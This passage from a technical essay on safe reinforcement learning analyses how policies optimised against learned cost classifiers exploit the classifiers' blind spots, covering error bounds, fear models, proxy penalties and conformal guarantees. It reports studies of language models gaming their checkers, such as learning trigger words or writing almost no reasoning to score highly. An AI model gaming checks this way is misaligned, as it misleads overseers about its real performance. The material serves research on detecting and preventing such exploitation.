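This formula, called the exponential tilt, multiplies each behaviour's original share by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) derive it in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* for language models with a reward and no cost, and interpret it as Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0$ as the prior belief and the reward as evidence. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the same derivation holds with $r-\lambda\hat c$ in place of $r$. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) traces the formula to older work on policy search.

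At the bus stop, with $\lambda=2$ and $\beta=0.2$, the factors are $e^{1}\approx2.7$ for waiting, $e^{-5}\approx0.007$ for pushing through and $e^{5}\approx148$ for squeezing behind the shelter. Multiplying by the original shares gives 2.45, 0.0006 and 1.48. The missed violation therefore makes up $1.48/3.93$, or about 38 per cent, of the new policy. Other values of $\beta$ give the following percentages:

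| $\beta$ | Safe | Flagged violation | Missed violation | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 94.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 94.0 | 0.9 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 62.2 | 0.02 | 37.8 | 37.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | under 0.001 | 97.1 | 97.1 |

At first, optimising against the classifier makes the robot safer. At $\beta=1$ it commits about half as many violations as before. The violations that the classifier misses have more than doubled, but they are still too few to outweigh the fall in those it flags. As $\beta$ shrinks further, the predicted cost keeps falling while the true cost rises above its starting value. An engineer who checked the true cost only early on, and then relied on the predicted cost, would see the improvement but miss the reversal.

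Training for longer can have the same effect as lowering $\beta$. Suppose there is no penalty for distance from the starting policy, and each update multiplies a behaviour's share by $e^{0.1(r-\lambda\hat c)}$ before rescaling the shares. Fifty updates multiply it by $e^{5(r-\lambda\hat c)}$, which is the tilt with $\beta=0.2$. A hundred updates give the tilt with $\beta=0.1$, shown in the last row of the table.

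### Why raising the multiplier doesn't help

Dividing the missed share by the safe share gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{missed})}{\pi^*(\text{safe})}=\frac{0.01}{0.90}\,e^{(1-0.2)/\beta}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ has dropped out because both behaviours have a predicted cost of zero. Raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 therefore leaves the missed share at 38 per cent. Raising it from 0 to 2, with $\beta$ still at 0.2, increases the share of visits on which the robot squeezes behind the shelter from 9 to 38 per cent. Without a penalty, the robot would push through the queue on 77 per cent of visits. The penalty removes these flagged violations, and the other two behaviours take over their share in proportion to their weights.

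In the full training loop, if the limit allows a predicted cost on 2 per cent of visits, $\lambda$ settles at about 1.02. The robot then pushes through the queue on 2 per cent of visits, the most the limit allows, and squeezes behind the shelter on another 37 per cent.

A more accurate classifier helps, but less than its error rate suggests. Suppose new labels cut the missed share of the base policy from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. At $\beta=0.1$, missed violations still reach 77 per cent. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.078 cancels the tenfold improvement, because the ratio is proportional to the error rate but grows exponentially with $1/\beta$.

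### Averages and extremes

Real behaviours don't all earn the same score, so it matters which scores to compare. Studying language models that agree with users' false beliefs, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the change in how often any behaviour occurs equals the covariance, under the base policy, between that behaviour and the exponential factor, divided by $Z$. When optimisation is weak, a behaviour therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is higher than the mean reward of everything else. For a cost classifier, the equivalent comparison uses $r-\lambda\hat c$. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) test the formula on robot arms in *CRITICHACK* and add that the comparison should cover only behaviours that can replace one another.

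Under strong optimisation, a behaviour with a poor average score can win if its best examples outscore everything else. Wachi and colleagues showed this in a small numerical example. Of all the candidates, 39 per cent were safe and accepted by the filter, and 1 per cent were unsafe but wrongly accepted. The unsafe candidates had a true reward of 0.2, against 0.8 for the safe ones, but their learned reward was five times as noisy. As the pool grew, the top scorer was more likely to be an unsafe candidate that had scored highly by chance. The rate of unsafe picks rose from 2.3 per cent with a pool of one to 99.96 per cent with a pool of 8,192. When candidates were picked at random from those accepted, the rate stayed near its original level. The delivery robot can therefore gain from a blind spot even if most routes through it are slow, provided that it can find and repeat a fast one.

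The tilt describes the end point of an ideal optimisation over behaviours that the base policy already produces, so $\pi^*(b)$ is zero whenever $\pi_0(b)$ is zero. Actual training can stop before that end point, and it can produce behaviours that the base policy never showed, so the percentages are better read as showing the direction of change than as forecasts.

### Random and systematic errors

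In the bus-stop example, the classifier misses one violation in ten. If it missed the same proportion at random, with a fresh draw each time regardless of how the robot got past the queue, both kinds of violation would have an average predicted cost of 0.9 and a score of $1-2\times0.9=-0.8$. At $\beta=0.2$, total violations would then fall from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. With systematic misses and the same error rate on the base policy, total violations rise to 38 per cent.

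Random errors weaken the penalty without giving the agent anywhere to hide from it. If the rates of false positives and false negatives, $p_{FP}$ and $p_{FN}$, are the same everywhere, the average predicted cost is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c\mid c]=p_{FP}+(1-p_{FP}-p_{FN})\,c.$$

An unsafe action still has a higher cost than a safe one as long as the bracket is positive, and a larger $\lambda$ can restore the original difference.

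Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from experiments that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it errs. The studies they survey all train language models, using a program or another model to check the answers and reward those it accepts. A checker that accepts a wrong answer makes the same kind of mistake as a cost classifier that misses a violation. In one study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and the model's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent without flips. However, a different model collapsed when only 30 per cent were flipped.

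Wrong acceptances do much more damage when a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker altered to accept any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", a model learned to begin with it and then do mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation program code followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 per cent for "Certainly" and 0.6 per cent for "python", compared with 85.6 per cent with a correct checker. The models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

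Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the words to how often the model produced the trigger before training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. They also tried a checker that accepted answers close to the correct one, and then halved the accepted range by allowing errors in one direction only. The narrower checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, yet the models trained with it ended up worse. This is direct evidence against ranking classifiers by error rate alone.

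Some recurring errors do little harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied programming problems whose tests let some incorrect programs pass. Training on these tests raised the reward by 8.4 points and left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Wrong acceptances did not grow over 800 steps, according to Gupta and Joshi, so the model did not learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

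These findings may not apply to robots, for two reasons. First, 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Second, a language model can't choose which questions it receives, so it can't make an error tied to a particular question occur more often. A robot can return to the street corner where an error occurs, so it may be able to exploit that kind of error.

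A frozen classifier also gives identical frames the same score every time, so even a labeller's random mistake can become a permanent error if the network memorises it. Such mistakes are more likely to cancel out if the network averages over many similar frames.

### Three origins of a blind spot

A blind spot is a region where the classifier makes systematic false negatives. It can arise in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

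People may have labelled the region wrongly. If an operator takes over late, for example, the unsafe frames before the takeover are labelled "safe", and more labels from the same operators would repeat the mistake. Shapira and colleagues analyse a similar problem in language models, where raters who prefer agreement pass that preference on to the learned reward. In their account, optimisation amplifies this existing bias.

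The classifier may also be wrong in a region because nobody labelled any states there. If the training frames contain no people behind glass, the classifier has to extrapolate from people in the open, and it may do so badly. These states are out of distribution, and the obvious remedy is to label some of them.

A small change in the image can also change the classifier's decision in a region with plenty of correct labels. For example, the classifier may flag a pedestrian beside the shelter in nearly every frame but miss the same pedestrian when a reflection falls across one corner of the image. Labelling more ordinary frames may not help much, because the classifier already gets those right.

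To tell these apart, engineers can collect missed violations from new runs and find the most similar frames in the training set. They should measure similarity with a different network, since the classifier's own features may make different frames look alike. Several people then relabel the similar frames without seeing the old labels. The engineers also make small changes to each missed frame, such as shifting it by a few pixels or altering the brightness, and run the classifier again.

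| Origin | Similar training frames | Their labels | Classifier's output after small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | many | wrong | mostly still "safe" |
| Missing coverage | few or none | nothing to check | hard to predict |
| Fragile decision | many | right | often returns to "unsafe" |

If retraining the classifier on the same frames with corrected labels removes the blind spot, wrong labels were probably the cause. Saunders and colleagues, for example, cut deaths in the game Road Runner twentyfold by correcting mislabelled frames. However, a blind spot can have more than one cause, and the test assumes that the frame contains the information the classifier needs, which the colour images in the hotplate experiment did not.

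### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed to make a model err. The standard ones are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the model's error, then changes every pixel by the same tiny amount in that direction. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied such attacks to agents playing four Atari games. All three training algorithms tested produced vulnerable agents, though agents from two of them were more resistant than those from the third.

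A delivery robot can only present its classifier with what its camera records from places it can drive to. It can change the angle, distance and timing, but it can't change the colour of a pedestrian's coat. This rules out most of the images available to an attacker who can edit pixels directly, but the classifier may still misjudge some of those that remain.

In one of the simulated games in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The researchers froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker by trial and error, giving it access to the runner's actions but not to the network behind them. The blocker never learned to stand up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner lost 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent against a normal opponent. When the researchers replaced the runner's view of its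 opponent with a fixed, typical position, the runner won 99 per cent of games. The blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, with hardly any physical obstruction.

Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games, although the runner had not trained against anything like them. Unfamiliar observations alone therefore rarely defeated the runner. The trained blocker had found the few strange positions that did, in under 3 per cent of the training steps the runner had needed. The pattern isn't universal, because random and motionless opponents won 30 to 50 per cent of the time in a penalty shoot-out game. But the blocker results suggest that testing a cost classifier on randomly chosen unusual states can make it look much safer than it will be once a policy is optimised against it.

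The result only partly applies to cost classifiers. The frozen model was a policy, and the blocker was rewarded for defeating it. A delivery robot gains from a missed violation only if the violation also speeds up a delivery. The experiment shows that an agent can find harmful inputs among the states it can physically reach, but not how often those inputs coincide with higher reward.

### Searching with and without the gradient

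The blocker searched by trial and error. Saunders and colleagues likewise describe their game-playing agent as randomly searching for adversarial examples. Such a search needs only the classifier's output, but it must find an error by chance before it can reinforce that error.

Some planners and training methods instead use the classifier's gradient, which shows how to change the input slightly to lower the score fastest. If a robot plans 50 steps ahead with two controls per step, its plan consists of 100 numbers. A search without gradients has to try many variations to learn which numbers matter. If the world model and the classifier are both differentiable, one backward calculation through them shows how to adjust all 100 at once. These methods use the classifier's score between 0 and 1, because the yes-or-no output after the threshold is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient.

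How realistic a planner's solutions are depends on what it can change. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) studies a planner that adjusts the intermediate states of a plan as well as the actions. When the planner followed the gradient through the states, it could find what was effectively a pixel attack, a tiny alteration to almost any state that made the world model predict arrival at a distant goal in one step with no action at all. Gradients through the actions were more reliable, so the method keeps those and blocks the gradient through the state inputs. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead tries to make the world model less fragile by training it on states altered by the fast gradient sign method, and reports that optimising plans against it becomes more stable.

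Both studies concern predictions of the next state. A planner that adjusted states freely to minimise a learned cost would presumably have the same problem. It would alter the imagined scene until the classifier's score dropped, while the robot stayed just as close to the pedestrian. Planners that sample whole action sequences and keep the best ones avoid this problem because the world model predicts every state they consider from actions. According to Psenka and colleagues, these planners perform worse as plans get longer.

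A model that withstands gradient attacks may still fail under trial and error. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested learned models that score the steps of a mathematical argument. They first used gradients to search for text that would raise the scores of flawed arguments. Adding 100 tokens (short pieces of text) raised the smallest model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same method lowered the score from another model, built on Qwen, from 0.66 to 0.44. The researchers think this is because that model's overall score is the score of the weakest step, so text that raises one step's score can lower another's.

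They then trained language models by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. The models scored above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4 per cent of the problems. Against the Qwen-based scorer, which had resisted the gradient search, the model learned to write so little reasoning that its answers contained no wrong steps. The equivalent test for a cost classifier would be to train a policy against it in simulation and have people label a random sample of the states the policy visits.

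## What error bounds guarantee and what they assume

Labelling the states that a trained policy visits takes people's time and can't start until the policy exists. It would be easier to work out the policy's true cost from the classifier's error rate on frames that are already labelled. The mathematics is short, but every version of it depends on how much the states the policy visits differ from those frames.

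### From labelled frames to visited states

Let $C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi c$ be the true share of time that a policy spends unsafe, and let $\hat C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi\hat c$ be the predicted share. Then

$$|C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)|\;\le\;\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi\,|c-\hat c|.$$

For costs of 0 or 1, the right-hand side is the classifier's error rate under the policy's occupancy measure. The bound holds for any classifier and any policy. But engineers usually know a different error rate, $\varepsilon=\sum_{s,a}\mu\,|c-\hat c|$, where $\mu$ is the label distribution.

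To get from one to the other, let $w=\rho^\pi/\mu$ be the density ratio, which is how many times more often the policy visits a state and action than the labelled data did. Replacing $\rho^\pi$ with $\mu w$ gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho^\pi\,|c-\hat c|=\sum_{s,a}\mu\,w\,|c-\hat c|\;\le\;(\max w)\,\varepsilon.$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives an alternative. It limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square values:

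$$\sum_{s,a}\mu\,w\,|c-\hat c|\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\mu w^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,a}\mu\,|c-\hat c|^2}\;=\;\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\mu\,(w-1)^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's occupancy measure from the label distribution. It is zero when the two are identical, and large ratios $w$ increase it quickly because $w-1$ is squared. The last step holds because an error of 0 or 1 equals its own square.

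Suppose 98 per cent of the delivery robot's labelled frames are safe and 1.9 per cent are unsafe and correctly flagged. The remaining 0.1 per cent come from a narrow corridor between a café's tables and a wall, where the robot always brushes past people and the classifier always returns "safe". The classifier makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.9 per cent. The corridor is the quickest way to many customers, and the trained policy spends half its time there and the rest in safe states. The policy's predicted average cost per step is therefore 0, although its true average is 0.5.

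The policy visits the corridor 500 times as often as the labelled data did, so the density-ratio bound is $500\times0.001=0.5$, exactly the true cost. For the other bound, $1+\chi^2$ is about 250, which gives about $\sqrt{250\times0.001}=0.5$. Because the example reaches the first bound exactly and the second nearly, tightening either in general requires another assumption. The exponential tilt described earlier can make a policy this concentrated.

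The two bounds can differ a great deal for other policies. The table keeps $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 per cent.

| How the policy differs from the labelled data | Largest ratio | Bound from ratio | $\chi^2$ | Bound from $\chi^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends half its time in the corridor | 500 | 50% | 249 | 50% |
| Spends half its time in an area that supplied a quarter of the frames | 2 | 0.2% | 0.33 | 3.7% |
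| Spends 0.1% of its time in a place that supplied one frame in a million | 1,000 | 100% | 1.0 | 4.5% |

The density ratio works well for a policy whose behaviour changes moderately everywhere, but a single rarely visited place can make it useless. The chi-squared bound tolerates such a place, but it gives $\sqrt{0.001}$, or 3.2 per cent, even for an unchanged policy, so with this classifier it could never confirm that a policy meets a 2 per cent limit.

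Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, avoid this problem by bounding how much the gap changes, instead of the gap itself. Their bound is the standard deviation of the error under the starting distribution multiplied by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so it vanishes when nothing moves. They prove it for learned rewards, but the same algebra covers costs:

$$C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

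With a predicted cost of 0 and a limit of 2 per cent, this allows a $\chi^2$ of up to 0.36. The policy in the second row of the table would already use most of that.

For their robots, Bakshi and Bose sample many plans around a policy copied from the labelled data, score them with a reward learned from human comparisons, and favour the high scorers, rather than training a policy against the learned model. Picking the best of 256 plans gives a $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ of about 16, almost the same as for the robot in the corridor. Searching harder cut the true return by up to 76 per cent, while the learned reward still matched 75 to 97 per cent of held-out labels. Bakshi and Bose also prove that a planner is guaranteed to do better than its starting point only if the errors vary less across the candidate plans than the learned scores do, however the plans are weighted.

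They estimated that variation by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, then used the estimate to limit the search. On two robot-arm tasks, the limited search kept 86 to 94 per cent of the copied policy's return. It was the safest remedy they tested, though it can't detect a bias that the learned reward shares with the ranker.

All these bounds require the policy to visit only states that the label distribution covers; otherwise the density ratio and $\chi^2$ are infinite. They also require $\varepsilon$ to be known, and confirming an error rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 error-free frames, compared with the 300 needed earlier for 1 per cent. The density ratio depends on the trained policy, so engineers can estimate it only after training, usually with another network that has its own errors.

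### Intrinsic fear

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) offer a theorem in which the error vanishes as labels accumulate. Their method is meant for agents that forget. An agent that has avoided accidents for a while no longer has any in its recent experience, and its policy can drift back towards them. The method therefore keeps a permanent store of states that came shortly before an accident, and trains a "fear model" to predict whether an accident will follow within a few steps. During training, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times the fear model's output from the agent's value estimates. The researchers choose the weight $\lambda$, which doesn't respond to a cost limit as a Lagrange multiplier does.

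One of their two theorems limits how much reward the penalty can cost the agent. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best unpenalised policy $\pi^*$ spends at most a share $q$ of its time in danger. Then the best policy under the penalty loses at most $\lambda q$ of the average reward. The proof takes three steps:

1. Under the penalty, $\pi^*$ still scores at least its old reward minus $\lambda q$.
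2. The best policy under the penalty scores at least as much as $\pi^*$ does there.
3. The penalty only ever subtracts, so that policy's reward without the penalty is at least as high as its score with it.

In a toy game about a player on a hill, Lipton and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 40. Average reward in that game can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing if the best policy spends more than 2.5 per cent of its time in danger.

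The theorem assumes a perfect fear model and concerns reward, but its proof also limits the time a policy spends in danger. The penalised policy can't earn more reward than $\pi^*$, so to match the penalised score of $\pi^*$ it must spend no more time in danger than $\pi^*$ does. With a learned model, this limit applies only to time in states that the model flags. The robot in the corridor spends no time in flagged states, so it satisfies the limit even if the states it visits are dangerous.

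The other theorem deals with a learned fear model $\hat F$. Let $N$ be the number of labelled states and $V$ the VC dimension of the classifier family, which measures how many different labellings the family can fit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and with the same discount factor for planning as for the task, the average loss from using $\hat F$ in place of the true $F$ is at most of the order

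$$\lambda\,\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The loss penalizes real danger, including danger that $\hat F$ misses. If this theorem held for an ordinary classifier trained on $N$ labels, enough labels would rule out the corridor example.

The proof uses a bound of $3200\,(V+\log(1/\delta))/N$ on the error of $\hat F$ under the distribution of states visited by the policy that was optimised against $\hat F$. Learning theory gives such bounds only for the distribution that supplied the training samples, so the training states would have to come from a policy that doesn't exist until $\hat F$ has been trained. If they come from anywhere else, the bound must again be multiplied by the density ratio. Ten times as many labels might shrink the corridor's blind spot from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of frames, but if the robot can still spend half its time there, the ratio rises to 5,000 and the true cost stays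 at 0.5.

The appendix of the paper acknowledges the mismatch. In practice, Lipton and colleagues write, the fear model improves gradually, each version learning from the visits of a policy trained against the previous version. They therefore add a term proportional to

$$\int|\omega_{t+1}(s)-\omega_t(s)|\,ds,$$

where $\omega_t$ and $\omega_{t+1}$ are the states that successive policies visit. This repairs the argument, but for the move into the corridor the integral is 0.998, so the repaired bound allows an error rate of almost 100 per cent. They expect the term to shrink as successive fear models become more alike. It need not shrink, because when two routes are almost equally good, a tiny change in the classifier can switch the best policy from one to the other.

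Even with the right samples, reaching an error rate of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 42 million labels for a family with a VC dimension of 10. The algorithm draws half of each training batch from the danger store and half from a store of safe states, so its samples don't follow the distribution of any policy's visits. The even split gives rare dangers much more weight, but only those that led to an accident in the past.

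The games signal every accident, which probably protects these agents in practice. If the fear model misses a danger and the agent loses a life, the preceding states go into the danger store, a correction that a frozen cost classifier doesn't get. On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling off within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with and without a fear model lost lives at similar rates, though those with one scored more points.

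### Correlated proxies

If the problem comes from the policy moving away from the labelled data, the training objective can penalise that movement. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives how large the penalty should be. The paper studies rewards rather than costs. In its terms, a proxy reward $\tilde R$ is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward $R$ is $r>0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy can therefore be arbitrarily wrong in states that the base policy never visits. The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

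A cost classifier fits this definition if we treat $-c$ as the true reward and $-\hat c$ as the proxy. If the robot's labelled frames came from its base policy, the correlation between true and predicted cost is 0.974, yet moving into the corridor raises the true cost from 2 to 50 per cent.

Write $J(\pi,R)$ for the average reward under a policy's occupancy measure, $\pi_0$ for the base policy, and $\sigma$ for a reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The theorem is

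$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

with $\chi^2$ now measured from the base policy's occupancy measure. To prove it, rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them $Z$ and $\tilde Z$. The difference $\tilde Z-rZ$ has mean 0 and variance $1+r^2-2r\cdot r=1-r^2$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, moving to the new policy can raise the average of that difference by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

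For the corridor, the theorem allows the true cost to rise by up to 0.492, and it actually rises by 0.48. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation, which is 0.48 for these numbers. They also train policies directly against that worst case, and in their experiments these policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues.

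That penalty comes from rearranging the theorem. The policy maximises

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The penalty is zero for the base policy, so the best policy for this objective scores at least as well as the base policy. The right-hand side of the theorem is then at least zero, which rules out reward hacking. But the best policy may be the base policy itself. Laidlaw and colleagues construct small problems in which some policy improves both the true and the proxy reward without visiting anything new, but the bound is never above zero.

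The chi-squared penalty differs in two ways from the usual one in language-model training, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between action probabilities. First, it increases much more with extreme probability ratios. For the corridor policy, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is only about 2.8, while $\chi^2$ is 249. Second, it applies to the states that a policy reaches as well as to its actions, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

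The divergence between occupancy measures can't be calculated directly, so the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and uses its output to estimate the ratio of the two measures. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato watering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
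| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty prevented reward hacking in all four tasks. For glucose, it achieved most of the improvement available from training on the true reward, but for the pandemic it achieved about a ninth. The proxy rewards in these tasks were written by hand. A fifth task used a learned proxy, a small reward model for language-model answers, and a larger model served as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37, compared with 9.16 after training without a penalty and 16.94 after training with the chi-squared penalty. States don't persist between answers in that task, so its results can't show whether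 penalising occupancy is better than penalising actions.

For each method, Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, but a team that has only a proxy can't choose the strength that way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty holds the policy back if the base policy is poor, while a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

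For safe reinforcement learning there is a further limit, since the theorem compares a policy with the base policy and not with a cost limit. At the bus stop described earlier, the base policy was unsafe on 10 per cent of visits. A policy that is guaranteed to be no worse may still be unsafe on 10 per cent of visits when the limit is 2. It also matters which quantity the theorem covers. If an engineer applies it to reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, with $\lambda=2$, a policy that gains 0.3 in reward and adds 0.1 to the true cost counts as an improvement. Applied to cost alone, the theorem becomes

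$$C(\pi)\;\le\;C(\pi_0)+\frac{\sigma_c}{r}\left(\frac{\hat C(\pi)-\hat C(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\hat c}}+\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

An engineer could label a sample of the base policy's states to estimate $C(\pi_0)$ and $r$, then compare this bound with the limit. In the corridor example, where the base policy is exactly at the 2 per cent limit, even a policy with a predicted cost of 0 passes only if $\chi^2$ is at most 0.38. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints, and this applies to learned costs too.

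### Guarantees from human stops

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It doesn't need an accurate classifier, because it uses past examples to set a threshold with a known miss rate. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, have a person watch a policy's runs and stop each one when it becomes unsafe. The last state of each stopped run is an error state. Given $N$ of them and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the basic method is as follows:

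1. For each error state, measure the distance to the nearest other error state.
2. Sort these distances and take the $k$-th smallest as a radius, where $k$ is $(N+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
3. Flag every state within that radius of any recorded error state.

With 25 error states and a tolerated miss rate of 20 per cent, $k$ is 21, and the method flags a new error state with a probability of at least 21 in 26, or 81 per cent. The argument relies on exchangeability. If the new error state comes from the same distribution as the others, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in the ranking. A poor measure of distance causes more false alarms but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. A refined version also uses the distance to known safe states, which reduces false alarms.

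This directly limits false negatives. If the labelled policy becomes unsafe in 52 per cent of runs, it does so without warning in at most $0.2\times52$, or about 10, per cent of runs. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights of a camera-guided quadcopter that had to fly through a gate, and stopped 45 of them. Over 20 random splits of these flights, the average miss rate stayed below the tolerated rate for every image encoding.

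The guarantee holds on average over the labelled sets the researchers might have collected, so the result for a particular set can be worse. A warning counts as successful even if it comes just as the person stops the run, which may be too late to help unless the person stops runs early. The guarantee also applies to a count of runs, whereas a CMDP's limit applies to discounted time.

When the policy changes, so can its errors. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of error states, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Feldman and colleagues show that

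$$\Pr(\text{flagged})\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\frac{N}{N+1}\,(2d-d^2).$$

(The printed theorem has this inequality reversed, but the proof supports the version given here.) With 25 error states and a tolerated miss rate of 10 per cent, a distance of 0.1 already allows the miss rate to rise to 28 per cent. Some changes do less harm. In a simulation of a quadcopter flying among four pillars, the researchers varied how often flights began on each side of the room, and therefore which pillars the quadcopter hit. The miss rate stayed near the intended 5 per cent when the labelled flights included both kinds of collision, but when one kind was absent from them, the miss rate rose close to the bound as that kind became more common.

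Optimising against the classifier produces one of the worst possible changes. If a new policy avoids the flagged region, all its remaining errors are outside that region, so the classifier misses them all. With a tolerated miss rate of 10 per cent, about 90 per cent of the old policy's errors were inside the region, so $d$ is around 0.9 or higher and the guarantee is vacuous. Feldman and colleagues make the same point about constraining a policy to avoid the region.

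In their tests, the original planner, which knew nothing about the pillars, collided in 52 per cent of flights. With the flagged region as a constraint, it collided in 32 per cent of 50 test flights, and with a softer penalty in 30 per cent. Avoiding the region seems to have helped, but the remaining collisions gathered near the corners of the obstacles. Across repeated experiments, making the threshold more cautious by lowering the tolerated miss rate brought these planners little or no improvement, because the errors had moved elsewhere. Unlike policies trained with a Lagrange multiplier, these planners work under a near-hard constraint, but both avoid what a frozen classifier flags.

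A backup controller did better, with collisions in 14 per cent of flights. It leaves the original planner in charge until a planned state enters the flagged region, which triggers an alarm, and then steers towards a recorded safe flight. Before the alarm, the robot behaves exactly as it did when people labelled its behaviour, so the calibration still applies, but there is no guarantee afterwards. If missed alarms were the only cause of collisions, the expected collision rate would be at most about 5 per cent. The rate in the single set of 50 flights was well above this, although the average over many repetitions came close to it.

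Other researchers have tried to extend a guarantee from one policy to the next. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) treats each policy update as a disturbance and enlarges the safety margin by a constant times the size of the update. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise adds an offset to a threshold that is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. Both methods assume a known limit on how much the calibrated score can change when the policy changes. This assumption is plausible for smooth quantities such as errors in predicting how a pedestrian will move. But if the classifier has a blind spot, a slightly different turn at a corner can change its error from 0 to 1, and the margin would have to cover the full jump.

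Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, pair a safety classifier with separate labelled data, which they use to measure how often the classifier is wrong. They prove that their system meets a chosen safety probability if these data are close enough to the inputs the system will receive. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine those inputs, so training can shift them too far from the labelled data for the guarantee to hold.

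A guarantee that is valid for each policy separately can fail when it is used to choose between policies. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), picking the most ambitious policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk has been underestimated, so the guarantee no longer holds. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes a related difficulty for agents that keep learning, because each policy depends on past data and determines the data that come next.

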